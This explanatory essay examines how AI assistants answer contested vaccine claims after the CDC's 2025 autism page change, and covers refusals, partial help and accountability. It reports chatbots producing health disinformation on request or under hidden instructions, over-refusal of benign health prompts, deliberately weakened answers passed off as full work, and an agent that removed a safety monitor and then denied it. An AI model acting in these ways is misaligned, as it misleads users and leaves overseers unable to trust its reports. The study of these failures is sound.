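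A citation helps only if it leads to a real document that supports the claim. CIDRAP reported that in the February 2025 audit of five chatbots, the median reference list scored 40% for completeness. KFF found that Gemini cited specific studies but typically gave no links and sometimes got details wrong. Copilot gave links, but some led to another site's summary instead of the research. A reader who followed one of those links could confirm that someone had made the claim, but not that the study supported it.

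These tests covered older models, and newer ones with better search may well invent fewer references. But a model that accurately cites a real document can still mislead people if the document is wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a study in the Lancet that tested whether chatbots would accept fabricated medical claims. The most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of the claims, and the worst accepted more than half.

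Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that models accepted nearly half of the false claims in realistic hospital discharge notes, but only about one in ten of those in social media posts. It is reasonable to trust a hospital more than a stranger online, but the models seem to have relied on how the document looked, which anyone can copy.

Ranking sources by reputation would filter out many forgeries, because a fake hospital note on an unknown site would rank low. It would not help when a reputable institution itself publishes a misleading document.

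### The CDC's change of position

The CDC wrote in the December 2024 version of its page *Autism and Vaccines* that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, and that no vaccine ingredient was linked to autism. On 19 November 2025, it replaced the page with one claiming that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The CDC also wrote that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

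The CDC justified the change by arguing that its old statement had broken the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. The CDC's scientific argument differs for the two groups of vaccines it discusses.

The CDC argued that no study had ruled out autism as an effect of the vaccines babies receive in their first year, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTaP). It quoted a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which had found the evidence on DTaP "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship. The quotation is genuine, but FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly tested specific suspicions rather than each vaccine separately. They looked at a mercury-based preservative, aluminium, and the number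 of proteins and sugars in vaccines, and repeatedly found no association with autism.

For MMR, the CDC acknowledged that reviews had found no association "with a high strength of evidence". It objected that all the studies were observational, many came from other countries, and they might have missed vulnerable subgroups. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that a randomised trial would be unethical because it would mean withholding the vaccine from some children. Anders Hviid, who worked on the Danish studies, saw no reason the results would not apply to American children. His 2019 study had examined one possible vulnerable subgroup, children whose siblings had autism.

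The new page is weakest on aluminium. Hviid and colleagues had found no link with autism in more than 1.2 million Danish children, but the CDC picked out a higher rate of one autism-related diagnosis in part of the data. The journal's editor had already pointed out that the study's secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect and each comparison had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, about 27 (540 × 0.05) would look significant by chance.

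The page attracted objections from medical societies, autism groups and some politicians:

- The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, Susan Kressly, cited more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people. Sean O'Leary, who chairs the academy's infectious disease committee, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he did not know whether people could still trust the CDC.
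- The Autism Science Foundation, the Autism Society of America and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network all condemned the page, as KFF Health News reported.
- Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, called any suggestion that childhood vaccines cause autism "wrong, irresponsible".

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, defended the page. Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, told CBS News that studies had "not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that health agencies had dismissed research into possible biological mechanisms. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime critic of vaccines. Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation said in a report carried by KRDO that HHS administrators had supplied the new text and that no CDC scientist had vetted it.

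The CDC left the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", above the new text and added an asterisk. In a footnote, the agency explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Cassidy, who had backed Kennedy's nomination after receiving promises about vaccines. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the agency changed the page again in July 2026 and Cassidy agreed to support the nominee for CDC director, but the statement about evidence stayed. The footnote now refers to continuing research and no longer mentions the agreement.

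The heading on the CDC page can mislead AI assistants because the retrieval system passes only parts of a page to the model. One assistant might receive the heading and cite the CDC as evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, while another might receive the first paragraph and cite the same page for the opposite view.

Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by August 2026 Kennedy's research had produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. President Trump nevertheless blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism that month and ordered changes to them. Brown (2026) found in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer felt able to send families to the CDC for information, and that some were writing their own guidance.

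### How assistants answered after the change

There is little evidence on how the new page affected assistants. The best available test is an informal one from autumn 2026, when staff at a University of Pennsylvania research centre asked ChatGPT questions about the measles vaccine. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT said the best available evidence shows that the vaccine does not cause autism, but cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses when describing the schedule. It seems to have accepted the agency's advice on the schedule without following its new position on autism. A single trust weight for the whole CDC site would not produce that result.

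ChatGPT did worse when the staff asked for key papers showing health risks of the MMR vaccine. It said it would separate papers on real side effects from papers that later research had contradicted, but it listed no papers. Someone who already suspected a cover-up would have found this reply less convincing than a short list with honest comments.

Gounder, a physician, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics and got both right and wrong answers. On at least one vaccine question, the chatbot contradicted President Trump, who had claimed that the country was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. It replied that the CDC issues guidance, not requirements, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*).

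None of these tests compares answers from before and after November 2025. Researchers could approximate that comparison, because copies of the old CDC page survive. They could give a model the old page in half of its trials and the new page in the rest, then ask how likely it is that MMR causes autism. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much the model relies on the agency's current text.

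If models relied on it heavily, their answers could plausibly influence the many people who have no firm view. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of US adults had heard the claim that MMR causes autism, but that fewer than 5% were certain it was true and most were unsure.

### Three rules for choosing an authority

The table compares three possible rules for handling a conflict like this one. It shows how an assistant following each rule would answer an American parent who asks whether MMR causes autism.

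| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Follow the national health authority | Studies haven't ruled out a link |
| Follow the weight of published evidence | No, and large studies have looked for a link |
| Report the disagreement and its grounds | Medical societies say no, the CDC disputes this, and here are their reasons |

Following the national authority has advantages. The rule is easy to state, and voters have some control over a government agency but none over an AI company. An agency may also know things before journals publish them, as in the spring of 2021, when the CDC was already investigating reports of myocarditis in adolescents. The rule works best for questions the authority can settle by decision, such as which vaccines a country recommends.

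Following the health authority in the user's own country works badly for questions about cause and effect. Halladay said that Britain, Canada, Mexico and countries in Europe still held that vaccines do not cause autism. Under this rule, a parent in Detroit would get a different answer from a parent in Canada, although the vaccine has the same effects in both countries. The American answer would also have changed on 19 November 2025 without any new study of MMR.

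Meta faces a similar problem. Its current *Misinformation* rules still list "vaccines cause autism" among the claims it removes. Meta removes such claims when "public health authorities conclude" that they are false and likely to lead people to refuse vaccines, but it doesn't specify which authorities. If it meant only the CDC, its stated reason for removing the claim would no longer apply. When Facebook first adopted rules of this kind, the WHO and the CDC agreed, so the company didn't have to choose between them.

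Following the published evidence gives the right answer on MMR, and a different but suitable one on DTaP. An assistant could say that researchers have found no sign that DTaP causes autism, but have studied that vaccine on its own much less. But somebody has to weigh the evidence. Counting papers would favour whoever publishes most, and a model that looks only for a significant result would be misled by the aluminium figure. New questions are harder because there may be little evidence to weigh. A company that trusts its model to overrule a health agency also takes on a lot of responsibility, since any mistake will reach a huge number of people.

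Reporting the disagreement avoids hiding anything and prepares parents who will come across the CDC page anyway. But it can create false balance. If an assistant gives two positions equal space whenever an authority dissents, a government can make it present a settled question as open by editing a web page. The assistant therefore still has to weigh the evidence, explain the grounds for each position, and say which is stronger.

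For questions about cause, the best policy is probably to follow the evidence and mention the authority's position when the user is likely to meet it. The earlier sample answer on MMR could then continue:

The CDC's website now says that studies haven't ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. The CDC made that change without a new study of MMR, and it accepts on the same page that reviews found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism. Its main objection is that the studies were observational. They were, but they were also large and compared vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones.

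The addition is less than 70 words long, and a parent can check it against the page.

The rules matter less for the other sample questions. US regulators and published studies agree that mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, so all three rules give much the same answer. Countries can reasonably make different recommendations on yearly boosters because they weigh costs and small benefits differently. The assistant should name the authority it is quoting and present the advice as a recommendation rather than a finding about what the booster does.

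In retrieval, this policy means setting a source's trust weight separately for each kind of claim. If a company in the earlier example reacted to the autism page by cutting the CDC's overall weight from 1.0 to 0.3, the page's score would fall to 0.28 and it would drop out of the top three. The parent would no longer learn that the CDC disagreed. The cut would also lower the scores of the agency's pages on vaccine schedules and side effects, topics on which it may still be the best source.

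### Government pressure on answers

A government that can change its web page may also want to change what assistants say. The White House pressed Facebook over vaccine posts in 2021. It has more direct influence over AI developers because federal agencies buy their products.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under it, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes putting scientific inquiry and objectivity first and admitting uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting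 the system down.

The order covers only what the government buys, and its examples concern race and sex rather than medicine. Read on its own, the first principle is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already ask of their models. But the government's own health agency, the CDC, now says the evidence on vaccines and autism is incomplete. An official could cite the CDC page and argue that a model fails to admit uncertainty if it answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism. There is no public sign that anyone has used the order this way, but its wording would allow the attempt.

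No public order in 2026 seems to have told private developers how to answer vaccine questions either. On mental health, some states have passed or proposed laws that restrict AI from providing therapy or advertising itself as therapy, while others focus on disclosure, consent and data protection, according to KFF's *Different State Regulatory Approaches Reflect Open Questions About AI Mental Health Tools* (2026). These measures regulate a service and don't require an assistant to take a position on a disputed fact.

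A government-run assistant can stop answering questions it previously answered, as America.gov's chatbot did. On 29 September 2026, it said that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. A day later, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it declined to answer the same question, on the grounds that it doesn't comment on politics or earlier elections. For a few hours it also stopped answering a question about grocery prices, according to Legum. It is unclear whether officials caused these changes.

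One argument for some government pressure is that AI companies have their own biases and nobody elected them. An agency that buys an assistant for its staff can also rightly insist that it be accurate. Officials may learn about a contaminated batch or a new side effect before the developer does, and it would be strange to forbid them from asking for a correction. If a chatbot gave dangerous dosing advice, most people would want a regulator to step in.

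But any power officials have to correct a false answer will also let them replace a true one. Someone who would have welcomed federal pressure on vaccine answers in 2021 might object to what those officials' successors could ask for in 2026. The effects could also spread beyond government. Legum reports that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped build America.gov. Both companies also serve the public, and a developer might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for federal agencies.

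Kennedy has given a reason to keep AI assistants independent of officials. Gounder reports that on the day America.gov opened, he said AI can offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and presented this as a way to stop deferring to official experts. But a second opinion on the CDC's advice is of little use if the department that runs the CDC can influence it.

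It makes sense for developers to treat a health agency's evidence differently from its demands. An agency should be free to send new data and explain why an answer is wrong, and the developer should check that data as it would anyone else's. Developers should be much more suspicious of requests to adopt the agency's wording or to stop answering, especially if the agency also awards contracts. They could publish such requests along with a dated record of changes to their source rules. A record like that for America.gov would have shown whether someone changed its instructions on the 2020 election or the model simply answered differently the second time.

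## Requests to write or spread a contested claim: refusing, helping in part and saying so

A developer's rules on sources affect what an assistant tells the person asking. But some users want text to give to other people, and an assistant that helps them may expose readers to a contested claim they never asked about.

### Five requests about the same claim

A user could ask an assistant to explain the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, summarise its supporters' case, write a persuasive essay for it, or write hundreds of posts repeating it in different voices. If the assistant is working as an agent, a program that can log in to accounts and carry out tasks by itself, the user could also ask it to publish the posts. The table gives invented figures for how many views the result might get, assuming 100 views per post.

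| Request | Views |
|---|---|
| Explain the claim | 1 |
| Summarise its supporters' case | 5 |
| Write a persuasive essay | 200 |
| Write 500 posts in different voices | 50,000 |
| Publish 500 new posts a day for 30 days | 1.5 million |

If one in five views leads to another through sharing, the last two totals rise by a quarter, to 62,500 and almost 1.9 million.

Limiting reach makes more sense for the posts, which would be read by people scrolling through a feed, like those Facebook was trying to shield, than for the explanation, which only the person who asked will read. An assistant can limit the posts' reach without changing what they claim, by writing one instead of 500 or by writing one and leaving the user to publish it. This is closer to demotion than anything an assistant can do to an answer about autism.

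The 500 posts would also mislead readers about who is speaking. Someone who sees ten worried parents in a thread will reasonably assume that ten families had a bad experience, when one campaigner invented them all. This would be deceptive even if the claim were true. For example, mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, but 500 invented patients would make it look far more common than it is. A health department that ordered 500 posts from invented young adults praising their boosters would also be deceiving people. A rule against invented witnesses would apply to all three campaigns, unlike Facebook's one-sided tiers.

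A researcher might have a good reason to ask for hundreds of posts, such as training a classifier to detect vaccine rumours, but an assistant usually can't check who is asking. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to assume good intentions when a user's purpose was unclear, and never to ask about it in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would probably achieve little, since a campaigner could claim to be a researcher. The assistant could instead supply the posts in a spreadsheet that labels each one as written by AI. This would suit the researcher, but it is weak protection because a campaigner could quickly delete the labels.

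### Full help, added context, partial help and refusal

An assistant can do everything the user asks, do it and add context, do part of it, or refuse. For the autism claim, reasonable responses might be:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Explain the claim | Full help, which includes saying that the claim is false |
| Summarise its supporters' case | Full help, with a note on where the arguments fail |
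| Write a persuasive essay | An essay that uses only real evidence, with context added |
| Write 500 posts in different voices | Part of the task, such as one post in the user's own voice |
| Publish the posts | Refusal to post as invented people |

A nurse preparing for a vaccination clinic might well want the summary. It should describe the arguments as the claim's supporters make them, including the one about a mercury-based preservative, and add that the MMR vaccine never contained that preservative.

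Requests for a persuasive essay are the hardest case. In 2025 OpenAI wanted its models to argue for almost any point of view on request. Its examples included an essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys and an argument that Stalin was a good leader, which the model wrote while noting that his regime caused millions of deaths. Newsroom America reports that under the October 2026 version, users can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one. Anthropic takes a similar view in its constitution, which applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and doesn't treat persuasive writing as lying when a user has requested it.

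These rules settle whether the model is being honest with the user, but the essay's readers may not know that anyone requested a one-sided case. Arguing that Stalin was a good leader also differs from arguing that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because the first claim is partly a value judgement and the second is false. A debating student still has a legitimate use for the MMR essay, and refusing to write it would protect few people because one essay has a small audience.

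Restricting the essay to real evidence is a reasonable compromise. The assistant could use parents' accounts of when they first noticed symptoms, but it wouldn't invent studies or patients. The conspiracy-theory experiment with GPT-4o suggests that this would also make the essay less persuasive, and so less useful to the campaigner, though it would still be good enough for the student's debate.

OpenAI's 2025 rules on text that users supply could allow more spread than this. They required the model to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or otherwise transform such text, even if it contained material the model would not normally write, on the reasoning that someone who already has the text gains little new ability to do harm. That reasoning holds for a parent who pastes in a leaflet and asks for a summary. But a campaigner who has the same leaflet translated into 40 languages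 can reach a much larger audience, even if the model adds nothing to its content.

### Posting as an agent

When an assistant publishes posts itself, they can go out without anyone reading them first. If a user has written one post and wants it published on their own account, the assistant does little more than a web browser would. The case for refusing is strong when the assistant would run hundreds of accounts under the names of invented people.

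OpenAI has a general rule that covers this. In 2025 it promised not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz found that commitment unchanged in the October 2026 version. The new version also bars the model from delegating a task to get around a prohibition, so an agent that shouldn't post as 500 imaginary parents shouldn't ask another agent to do it either.

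Another rule in the new version requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when it seems to be in a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Mowshowitz thought it odd to mention only side effects. The vaccine posts illustrate the problem, because misleading readers is the direct effect of publishing them and the whole purpose of the task.

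A model can't enforce a limit on volume by itself. Someone could ask for a single post in each of 500 conversations, and each request would look harmless. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that spam is hard to address through a model's behaviour because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards, so the company mainly deals with it at the level of the whole system. That presumably means watching for unusual activity across an account, which could catch the campaigner but also requires monitoring everyone else.

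### How safe completions work

If a model can only comply or refuse, its response often depends on a guess about what the user intends. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a July 4th celebration or building explosives, so a wrong guess means either refusing a harmless request or helping someone build a bomb. OpenAI calls such questions "dual-use".

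OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method trains a model on whether its answer is safe, instead of whether the request was acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the accompanying paper, describes two stages. The model first learns from examples that reason through OpenAI's written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. Unsafe content lowers an answer's score in proportion to its severity. Helpfulness raises the score, whether the model helps directly by doing what the user asked or indirectly, such as by suggesting a safe alternative.

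Suppose the score is a safety rating multiplied by a helpfulness rating, each from 0 to 1, and the company's policy treats mass-produced vaccine hoaxes as harmful. The ratings below are invented.

| Reply to the request for 500 posts | Safety | Helpfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all 500 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refuses and adds nothing | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Declines to invent parents but offers one post in the user's own voice | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

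The partial answer scores much higher than the other two. If the user had only asked whether MMR causes autism, a full and accurate answer would score 1.0 and a refusal would still score 0.10. This kind of training therefore discourages needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

Like demotion, safe completions are a middle course, and they depend just as heavily on the written policy. If a company copied Facebook's Tier 2 and counted true but frightening stories as harmful, the model would learn to play down real side effects while still sounding helpful.

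OpenAI tested safe completions in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. The method made answers to dual-use prompts safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and substantially increased helpfulness. Models trained this way consistently did better in human and automated evaluations. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. The gains on dual-use prompts may not carry over to vaccine claims, where the harm comes from persuading readers rather than from giving dangerous instructions.

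Later researchers have tried to improve refusals instead of replacing them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's refusal but shapes the reply to include an explanation and constructive alternatives. This seems well suited to the request involving invented parents, since that task has no acceptable version. Safe completions seem better for the essay, because the assistant can do most of what the user wants without inventing anything.

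### Evidence on refusals and on disinformation

Assistants rarely refuse straightforward vaccine questions. None of the 50 vaccine answers in Tiller's audit was a refusal, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

Models refuse harmless requests more often when they resemble harmful ones. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) contains nearly 32,000 such prompts in seven categories, including medical misinformation, and tests 30 models, among them GPT-5 and Claude 4. Some safety-focused models refused up to 80% of the hardest prompts. These prompts were designed to be difficult, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet a needless refusal. It suggests that the nurse who wants a summary of anti-vaccine arguments is more likely to be refused than the parent who asks whether the arguments are true.

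In *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance*, Menz, Modi and colleagues (2023) tested whether an OpenAI model would write health disinformation on request. It produced 102 misleading blog articles about vaccines and vaping in 65 minutes.

Companies differed widely in how well they prevented their chatbots from writing health disinformation. For *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models against the generation of health disinformation*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) asked several chatbots for articles claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Claude 2 refused all 130 requests, including attempts to trick it. ChatGPT, Google's Bard and a chatbot running Meta's Llama 2 together refused only 7 of 150. Effective safeguards were therefore possible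 in 2023, but some companies had not put them in place.

A developer can also turn a model into a source of disinformation without its users knowing. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion Into Health Disinformation Chatbots*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models hidden instructions to answer health questions incorrectly, in a scientific tone and with made-up references. The models gave 100 answers, 88 of which contained disinformation. Four models complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 8 of 20 cases. Here the users would be the victims, so a rule about what they may request would not protect them.

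All three disinformation studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so compliance rates may be very different now. The differences between companies are more informative than the rates, because they show that compliance depended on how each company trained and protected its model.

### Saying so

Silent limiting means reducing a post's reach or an answer's quality without telling the person affected. Suppose an assistant dislikes a debating student's request for a persuasive essay and deliberately writes a weak one without saying so. The student will assume this is the best the assistant can do and have no reason to look for a better essay. Facebook was similarly secretive about demotion, but it left authors' posts as they had written them.

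In Claude's constitution, Anthropic explicitly rules out passing off a watered-down result as Claude's best work, which it considers a form of dishonesty. Claude may help with part of a task or suggest a safer route to the same goal, but it should be open about declining. It doesn't always have to explain why. Companies that build products on Claude can narrow what it discusses, but they can't stop it from telling users what it won't help with, so those users can look elsewhere.

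OpenAI's 2025 rules were similar in most cases. In one example, a developer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In the recommended answer, the model says it can't use miles, then gives the distance in kilometres. OpenAI marked as misleading an answer that gave kilometres without comment. In another example, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, and the model writes it without the exclusion and explains what it left out. An assistant could respond the same way to the request for vaccine posts: "I can help you write one post about your own concerns, but I won't invent 500 parents."

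OpenAI made exceptions for developers. A developer could tell the model to conceal which company's technology it ran on, and the model would deflect the question. A developer could also have it answer from one side of a political debate, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know. If a seller of alternative remedies had the model answer from one side on vaccines, its customers could get a slanted answer without being told. OpenAI's usage policies restrict some kinds of deception, but OpenAI enforces them by punishing the developer afterwards.

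The rules for ChatGPT itself are stricter. OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 version also defines honesty as including truthfulness about what the model does. That should cover whether the model completed the task in full.

Training could still teach a model to leave out part of what the user wanted without saying so. The reward for safe completions measures safety and helpfulness, and a grader might rate an essay as more helpful if it doesn't mention the omission. A company could prevent this by having graders check for undisclosed omissions and give those essays lower scores.

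### When a notice gets in the way

Constant notices would be tiresome, and people would soon ignore them, as they probably ignored Meta's neutral labels. Anthropic lists needless caveats as a sign of an overcautious model. A notice can also spread the claim it mentions, for instance to a parent who asked only for the vaccination schedule.

Both objections are good reasons for the assistant to give a notice only when it provides less than someone asked for. It has nothing to disclose to the parent, who asked for a schedule and got one. The campaigner got one post after asking for 500, so the assistant should say so, usually in a single clause. That notice can't introduce the claim, because the campaigner already knows it.

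Deciding how much detail to give is harder. If an assistant says that it won't write more than 20 posts on a subject, a campaigner can ask for 20 at a time. Platforms have long used this argument to justify secrecy, and it is a strong one when someone is running fake accounts. An assistant can address it by saying that it has declined part of the task without giving the exact threshold.

### Holding an assistant's developer to account

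Published rules are the most developed form of accountability. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and Constantin notes that Microsoft released its own in September 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version of the spec as covering all the reasons its models should refuse a request. If a list like that is complete and up to date, someone whose vaccine question the model refuses to answer can look for the reason and, if it isn't listed, conclude that the model made a mistake. Facebook's users could not check a demotion this way.

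But the published rules have gaps. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and enforcement. Limits on mass posting mostly belong to monitoring and enforcement, so the public knows least about the limits on the requests with the greatest reach. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new version's examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. None of the examples discussed here deals with a persuasive essay for a false medical claim.

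A notice in the answer is useful only if it is true. Constantin reports a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. That agent's task was very different from writing about vaccines, but the case shows why a company can't rely entirely on a model's own account of what it did.

Outside audits can check that account, and researchers already test assistants without needing permission. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each. So few examples may reveal a broad failure but would probably miss a model that quietly weakens its answers on one medical subject.

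An auditor could look for silent limiting by asking an assistant for essays supporting a false vaccine claim and an equally false claim on an uncontroversial subject, then having people rate them without knowing the purpose of the test. Comparing essays on both sides of the vaccine question would be less informative, because an honest essay for a false claim should be weaker when less evidence supports it. If ratings on a ten-point scale typically vary by about 1.5 points, around 140 essays in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. If only the vaccine essays were unusually poor, and they carried no notice that the assistant had limited its help, that would suggest silent limiting.

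Users have the fewest options when they want to contest a particular answer. They can rate it, fill in a feedback form or argue with the assistant. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Spec, but changing the Spec doesn't settle an individual complaint. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues found in 2024 that companies lacked effective processes for reporting failed safeguards. Arguing is quick and may correct a simple misunderstanding, but the objection goes back to the same model that gave the answer, and a model that gives in to persistence will do so whether the user is a campaigner or a nurse.

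A company with a billion users could not have a person review every disputed answer, but it could review a random sample of complaints about refusals and partial answers and publish how often the complaints were justified. Meta's appeals process produced a similar figure for removed posts. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish one for refusals of health requests.
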